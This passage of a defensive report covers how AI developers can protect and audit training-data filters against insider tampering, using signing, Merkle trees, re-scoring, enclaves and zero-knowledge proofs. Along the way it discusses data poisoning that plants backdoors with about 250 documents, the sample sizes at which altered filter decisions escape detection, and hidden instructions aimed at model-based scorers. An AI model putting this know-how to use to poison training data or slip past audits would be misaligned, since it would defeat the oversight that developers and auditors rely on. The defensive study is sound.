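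A company could publish its methods and measured error rates while withholding the weights, threshold and canaries. Outsiders could then criticise the approach but not find errors on particular pages. Attackers could also use the published methods to build a similar filter and practise evading it, and the same evasions might work on the real one.

### Private information that filters can leak

Secrecy also comes up in research on how filters affect privacy. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) found that filtering training data can help an attacker learn whether a particular item was in that data. This happens when the filter's decision about one item depends on which other items are present.

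Deduplication is the main example. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain medical scan is in a training set, and the developer's software deletes every copy of any image that appears more than once. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker contributes a copy of the scan with a wrong label.
2. If the original scan is there, the software deletes both. If it isn't, the mislabelled copy stays and the model learns from it.
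3. The attacker queries the finished model to see whether it has learned the wrong label. If it hasn't, the original was probably in the data.

If the software keeps one copy at random, the attack is weaker, because the mislabelled copy disappears only half the time. The attack is stronger if the software also removes near-copies. Debenedetti and colleagues show how to make many images that are close enough to the target to count as its duplicates, but not close enough to count as duplicates of each other. If the similarity between each image and the target is 0.9, the similarity between any two of the images can be as low as 0.81. When the target is present, the software can remove many of these images at once, which is easier to detect than one missing image.

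This result is awkward because developers often deduplicate partly to protect privacy. The team also found that deduplication can invalidate the guarantee of differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much a model reveals about any one example.

Most learned filters should leak much less in this way. A filter with a fixed threshold scores each page separately, so removing one page reveals nothing about another. Ranking pages against each other makes their outcomes depend on one another, but the effect is tiny in a pool of billions. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe attacks on filters designed to remove poisoned data, and some of those filters compare examples with each other.

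"Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems" assumes that the attacker knows how the filter works. It does not count "privacy-through-obscurity" as protection, because secrets about a system's configuration probably won't last and many developers use the same few standard tools. One of its attacks, on the filter that stops the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from reproducing its training data, worked without any view inside the system. Keeping its filtering methods secret may help a company make such attacks harder, but it shouldn't promise privacy on that basis.

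### Exercises between attackers and defenders

Forethought proposes experiments that could help determine how valuable secrecy is. A defending team sets up its best filters and its best methods for auditing a trained model. An attacking team tries to train harmful behaviour into the model without being detected. If the attackers fail, the organisers give them more advantages, such as practice against the defences. Once the attackers succeed, the defenders try to improve their defences.

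The exercises are mainly meant to develop better defences before attacks become catastrophic, which the author expects only when AI systems are about as good as human experts at AI research. They should also help to forecast when that will happen and to identify which security measures are worthwhile. The company has little reason to hide the filter if the defenders usually win even when the attackers can study it, but compartmentalised teams are easier to justify if the defenders win only when the attackers can't.

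The author also wants the defenders' methods to work against new attacks. This matters because a filter that a team has tuned to catch one group's poisoned data may miss another group's.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar exercises run by the US government. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a company's systems, and private security firms would try to corrupt its models on separate test equipment. The proposal follows the example of Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the results contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command.

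The proposed programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and could become compulsory for some federal contractors by its third year. Detailed results would be classified and participating companies would receive anonymised lessons, so the public couldn't use the results to judge a particular company's filters.

Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure how to run an exercise on poisoning pretraining data, because later training may remove the planted behaviour. Testing the filter on its own avoids that problem because it doesn't require training a model. The defenders only have to count how many of the attackers' documents get through.

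### Official guidance and current practice

Official advice on data security already covers part of what Banerjee and Aarne propose. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends an append-only record of changes to data, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. It also recommends access controls, hashes to detect alterations, and a digital signature from whoever makes each change. It advises organisations to protect data from insiders as soon as the data arrives.

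The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, rather than for the companies that build the largest models. Its ten general practices concern data, but a developer could apply most of them to a filter, since its weights, threshold and labelled examples are also data. This would make a swap much easier to detect and would show who had changed a label. But none of the practices includes canary tests or requires several people to approve a change, so they offer less protection against an authorised employee who signs a harmful change under their own name.

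The agencies also suggest that buyers of datasets and models consider requiring a formal certificate that the product is free from known compromised data. This would be weak protection for a filter, because a supplier could sign the certificate without knowing about a backdoor, or could know about one and lie.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary standards for AI developers, with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against groups with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. The highest would defend against states that can assign 1,000 people and up to $1 billion to one operation. Banerjee and Aarne say the technology for this doesn't exist yet.

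There is less evidence about what developers do today. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025), which presents a way to fingerprint datasets, claims that after an attack most organisations can't say what data they used to train a model. Trail of Bits is a security company with an interest in stressing that gap, and its claim covers organisations of all kinds. Forethought's author suspects that the leading AI companies audit their finished models but don't track all their training data in a tamper-proof way or reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for another. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, the companies probably don't protect their data filters from swaps either, since a filter attracts far less attention than the model customers use.

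## Showing that the approved filter is the one that ran

A company that protects its filter from insiders may still have to convince a regulator, a customer or its own security team that the approved filter processed the data. A canary test checks only the filter running at the time of the test, so the company also needs a record that nobody can change without being detected. Someone then has to compare that record with what the filter does.

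### Signing the filter

A company can identify its approved filter by a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files that produce the same string.

The company has to hash the weights, the scoring code, the tokenizer (which splits text into words) and the settings together. Hashing only the weights would miss a changed threshold, a changed tokenizer, or an added line of code that keeps every page from a certain website.

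*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that suits such a bundle. The signing program lists every file with its hash, then signs the whole list, so combining the approved weights with a different settings file invalidates the signature. The signature is a separate file, so the company doesn't have to modify or repackage the filter.

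Companies already use the format for published models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle supports the format. A data filter is a model too, so a developer could use the same tools inside its own pipeline.

Anyone who steals a signing key can sign anything with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to reduce that risk. The program that trains the model obtains a certificate that is tied to its own identity or the developer's and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, an append-only list that the company can monitor. If an insider signs an unapproved filter in the company's name, the entry stays in the log, where colleagues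 can find it.

### Committing to the data with a Merkle tree

A signed filter file shows which filter should have run, but to show that it did, the company also has to record the input documents, the filter's decisions and the output documents. Banerjee and Aarne call for auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. The usual tool for billions of documents is a Merkle tree, which condenses a list of any length into one hash.

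Suppose a program hashes four documents, A to D. It then hashes A's and B's hashes together to get h(AB), and C's and D's to get h(CD). Finally, it hashes h(AB) and h(CD) together to get a single value called the root. If someone changes a word in document C, C's hash changes, and so do h(CD) and the root.

The tree also makes it easy to prove that one document was on the list. For document C, the company supplies the document, D's hash and h(AB). The auditor can recalculate the root from these and compare it with the published one, without seeing A, B or D. Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one document in a billion needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

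*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) uses a Merkle tree to protect the training data of a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound. Each entry combines a recording's identifier, its label, and the hashes of the sound file and of the features computed from it, so relabelling one truck recording as a car changes the root hash. Each pipeline stage signs its output. Before loading any data, the training program checks the root hash and stops if it doesn't match.

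A developer could adapt this design to a filter by using three trees, one each for the input, the decisions and the output. In the decision tree, the entry for the peroxide thread might contain the hash of its text, a score of 0.73, the word "keep" and the hash of the signed filter bundle. At 100 bytes per entry, the records for Olmo's 9.7 billion web pages would take up about 970 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. Sharif's 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force is not a standard, but it proposes something similar, in which a model would sign each output together with information about the model's origin.

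An auditor can compare the three lists without running the filter. Every document in the output should have a "keep" entry, and every entry should match an input document. This comparison would expose a poisoned page that someone added after filtering, but not one whose entry someone had changed from "remove" to "keep".

The company has to publish the roots before the auditor decides what to check, or it could rewrite the entries to suit the auditor's choices. It should also mix a secret random number into each document's hash. Otherwise anyone who sees a hash in a proof could test whether it belongs to a particular public web page.

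The records may have to remain trustworthy for a decade or more, so Dahme signs them with ML-DSA-65, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Someone who broke an older scheme could forge a signature on a false record, but that record still wouldn't match the original root if the company had published the root in an append-only log.

### Re-scoring a sample of documents

Even a complete set of entries could be false if the scores didn't come from the approved filter. An auditor can test this by re-execution, which means running the signed filter again on some of the recorded documents and comparing the new scores with the recorded ones.

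The calculation is the same as for canaries. If someone altered a share f of the decisions, n randomly chosen documents include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/f (the rule of three). The table applies this to a pool of a billion documents.

| Altered decisions | Documents to re-score for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 299 |
| 100,000 | About 30,000 |
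| 250 | About 12 million |

A filter swap or a lower threshold usually changes many decisions, so a few thousand re-scorings would probably reveal it. The change in the last row is much harder to detect, and it matters because 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Detecting it requires re-scoring twelve million documents, or 1.2% of the pool. That percentage barely depends on pool size, so detecting the same attack among ten billion documents would require about 120 million re-scorings.

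The auditor can reduce the work by sampling only the documents that the filter kept. Someone who wants to get poison past the filter has to change "remove" to "keep", so all 250 altered decisions are in that group. If the filter kept a tenth of the pool, the auditor needs only about 1.2 million re-scorings. The auditor would need a separate sample of removed documents to catch an insider who was discarding good data, but that insider would probably have to discard far more than 250 documents to do much harm.

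### Running the whole filter again

A complete rerun would check every decision and take about as much compute as the original scoring. Linear classifiers run fast enough that an auditor who has the data has little reason to check only a sample. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a paper on software audits, reports that one prediction from a logistic regression, a simple linear model, took 4.7 microseconds. At that speed, a billion predictions run one after another would take 78 minutes. A fastText filter is slower because it has to read the page and look up every word, but at a millisecond per page, 100 processor cores could still score a billion pages in under three hours.

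A large encoder needs far more computation, roughly two operations per weight for each token it reads. An encoder with 400 million weights therefore needs about 800 billion operations for a page of 1,000 tokens. A graphics chip (GPU) performing 50 trillion operations a second would take about 4,400 hours to score a billion pages. If the chip rents for a dollar an hour, the rerun costs about $4,400, while a sample of 12 million pages costs about $53.

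Even the larger sum is small for a company that trains large models. An outside auditor may find it harder to get a copy of a billion pages and permission to use it than to pay for the computing.

Two runs of the approved filter on the same pages can also produce slightly different scores, because using a different chip or batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding. A page that scored 0.5001 in the original run might score 0.4999 in the rerun and fall below a threshold of 0.5.

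Suppose rounding can shift a score by up to 0.001, and one page in 10,000 scores that close to the threshold. In a sample of 12 million pages, rounding could change up to 1,200 decisions, compared with about three changed by tampering. An auditor who saw only the decisions couldn't tell which changes came from tampering.

Recording the scores solves most of this problem. In an honest mismatch, the recorded and recalculated scores would be within 0.001 of each other, while a weapons document that someone had let through might have a recorded score of 0.2 and a recalculated score of 0.97. An insider could still hide altered decisions among pages very close to the threshold, but the approved filter nearly kept those pages anyway. A company could prevent this too by keeping the software, the hardware and the order of the calculations the same, or by using whole-number arithmetic, whose results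 don't depend on the order.

If a filter keeps the top 10% of pages, the auditor also has to check the cut-off, because it depends on every page's score. The auditor can do this without scoring every page again, by calculating the cut-off from the recorded scores and using re-execution to check that those scores are genuine.

### Secure hardware

Re-execution requires the auditor to see the documents and the filter. Companies may refuse because they regard both as trade secrets, and some data contains private information they can't share. An outsider can still check the filtering if it runs in a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. This is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it or interfere with the program.

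Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for running safety benchmarks in an enclave. An audit has five steps.

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and generates a new pair of encryption keys.
2. The hardware signs a hash of the software together with the new public key. The company and the auditor check this signature to confirm that they are dealing with a real enclave running the expected software.
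3. The company sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. Neither can see what the other sent.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and data.
5. The signed statement goes into a public transparency log.

For a filter, the enclave would load the signed bundle and the documents, check them against the published hashes, and sign the root of the decision tree. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar extension, from running benchmarks to scoring grant applications. It points out that applicants may hide instructions to the model in their text. The author of a web page could do the same to a filter that works by prompting a language model. Secure hardware would not prevent this, because the manipulated score would still come from the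 approved filter.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on Amazon's cloud with a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to fit the available memory. They compared this setup with the same compressed model running on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model running on a GPU.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
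| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because ordinary processors run large language models poorly. On the same number of cores, it was only about 10% slower than running without an enclave, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine. A fastText filter already runs on ordinary processors, so an enclave might multiply its cost by closer to 2.2 than 48, though nobody seems to have measured this. For models that need a GPU, Schnabl and colleagues think a finished system using secure GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

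Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, in this case Amazon, which also owned the data centre. Researchers have broken into enclaves before, for example by observing side effects of a calculation, such as its timing. Running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware would make a result harder to fake, but the model and data would leak if any one enclave failed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

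A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a manufacturer. The company runs a calculation on secret inputs and publishes the result with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the inputs except what the result gives away. The company can't feasibly produce a proof that passes the check unless it ran the calculation correctly.

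*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ZkAudit. The company first publishes hashes of its training data and model weights, with a proof that training on this data produced these weights. An outsider can then request any agreed calculation on the data and weights, and the company publishes the result with another proof. For a data filter, the outsider could ask how many recorded decisions differ from those made by the filter whose weights were hashed, and the number should be zero.

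Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but making one is slow. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. In one audit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved that none of 1,020 flower pictures closely resembled a copyright holder's image. The audit worked much like a filter, with a model processing each picture and a program comparing the result with a limit. It cost $108, or about 10.6 cents per picture.

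At that price, proving a billion decisions would cost $106 million, and proving a random sample of 12 million would cost about $1.3 million. These figures are only a rough guide for text. A linear classifier should be much cheaper to prove than an image model, and an encoder with 400 million weights would cost more.

ZkAudit depends on standard cryptographic assumptions. One version also uses public parameters that more than 75 participants generated together, and it is secure if at least one of them was honest. ZkAudit keeps the model's weights secret but reveals its architecture. It also uses fixed-point instead of floating-point arithmetic, which lowered the accuracy of the trained classifiers by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. A developer would have to use the same arithmetic in the pipeline or accept some mismatches near the threshold.

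More recent work has not made proofs practical for the largest models. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that researchers are beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training. It cites Kaizen, a system that combines proofs across many training steps more efficiently, as important for getting beyond toy examples. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* calls proofs computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of weights. Most data filters are hundreds or thousands of times smaller, so the number of documents is a bigger obstacle than model size.

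*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits and sampling for systems that process a continuous stream of data. Data filtering looks more like the second case. A company could commit to all the filter's decisions, use a public source of random numbers to choose a few thousand of them, and prove only those. This would be affordable and would detect most filter swaps, but it would almost certainly miss 250 altered decisions in a billion.

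### From the filter's output to the finished model

A company could run the approved filter and then train its model on different data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed tests for this kind of deception in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The company gives an auditor the training data, the code, and the copies of the model (checkpoints) that it saved during training. The auditor looks for signs that the declared data produced those checkpoints.

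The main test relies on the fact that a model predicts text better just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average error on unseen documents − error on d.

A page's score is a checkpoint's average error on unseen documents minus its error on that page, so errors of 3.20 and 3.05 give a score of 0.15. Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. The average score for each portion of data was highest at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on that portion. A company that invented some of its checkpoints would not reproduce this pattern. Testing 1% of the data is enough to detect the pattern, and Choi and colleagues report that their new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

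The company might also try to find a cleaner dataset that fits the finished model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random order of the training data from the hashes of all the documents. Changing one document changes the whole order, so the checkpoints would no longer match the data. They suggest using a Merkle tree for these hashes, and the tree that records the filter's output could also be used for this.

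The memorisation test can show that declared data is missing from the training run, but it can't detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. The auditor can instead repeat part of the training and compare the resulting weights. Even honest runs don't match exactly because of rounding differences, so the auditor has to allow some discrepancy. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added computer code equal to 5% of the declared data between two checkpoints, and the comparison revealed it.

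That addition came to about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues contain about 420,000 tokens, which is almost 60 times fewer and would fill less than one of the 18,000 batches in the GPT-2 run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't catch small additions and so can't yet detect backdoors planted this way. The method also requires the auditor to see the data and the weights, although they suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

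### A faithful record of a faulty filter

None of these methods helps if the filter was already degraded when the company approved it. The hashes would match, every re-scored document would get the recorded score, and the zero-knowledge proof would be valid.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list data poisoning among the attacks that ZkAudit doesn't prevent. ZkAudit also doesn't prevent a supplier from planting an undetectable backdoor in a filter, because the record would accurately show that the backdoored filter ran. Nor would it prevent a quality filter from removing one dialect by accident.

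The record does make other audits more useful. If experts measured a recall of 98% for a filter with a certain hash, the record shows that their result applies to the filter that processed the training data. If someone later finds a flaw in the filter, the company can use the record to identify the affected models and re-score the documents the filter kept.

### What EU rules require developers to document

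The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document how they made those models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form that companies following the code can use for this. Four items on the form concern data filters.

| Item | What the company describes | Recommended length | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
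| Data curation | How it cleaned and processed the data, including filtering | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies |
| Unsuitable sources | Any methods for detecting illegal content, CSAM, non-consensual intimate images or unlawful use of personal data | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Bias | Any methods for addressing identifiable biases in the data | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
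| Selection | How it obtained, selected and annotated the data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |

The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, has to request the information and state the legal basis and purpose of its request. It can ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. All recipients must respect trade secrets and keep the information confidential.

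Downstream companies, which build products on the model, are entitled to less information. The European Commission's *Annex 12*, the part of the Act that covers them, gives them a right to information about the data's type and origin and the curation methods. Under the code, they can ask for more if they need it to understand the model or meet their own legal duties, and the provider normally has 14 days to reply.

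The public gets only a summary of the training content, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* describes as a simple narrative that lists, for example, the main data collections. The code also encourages companies to consider publishing some of the other documentation.

Companies that sign the code must protect their documentation from unintended changes and keep old versions for ten years after releasing a model. These duties don't apply to qualifying open-source models unless the Act classes them as posing a systemic risk.

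A company could meet the recommended lengths by naming its filters and saying roughly what they remove. On the form, it is asked for evidence that the finished model is authentic, such as a secure hash, but it doesn't have to give a filter's hash, threshold or error rate. The AI Office can request additional information it needs for its work, which might include a signed record of the filtering. The company can provide that record only if it made one when it filtered the data.
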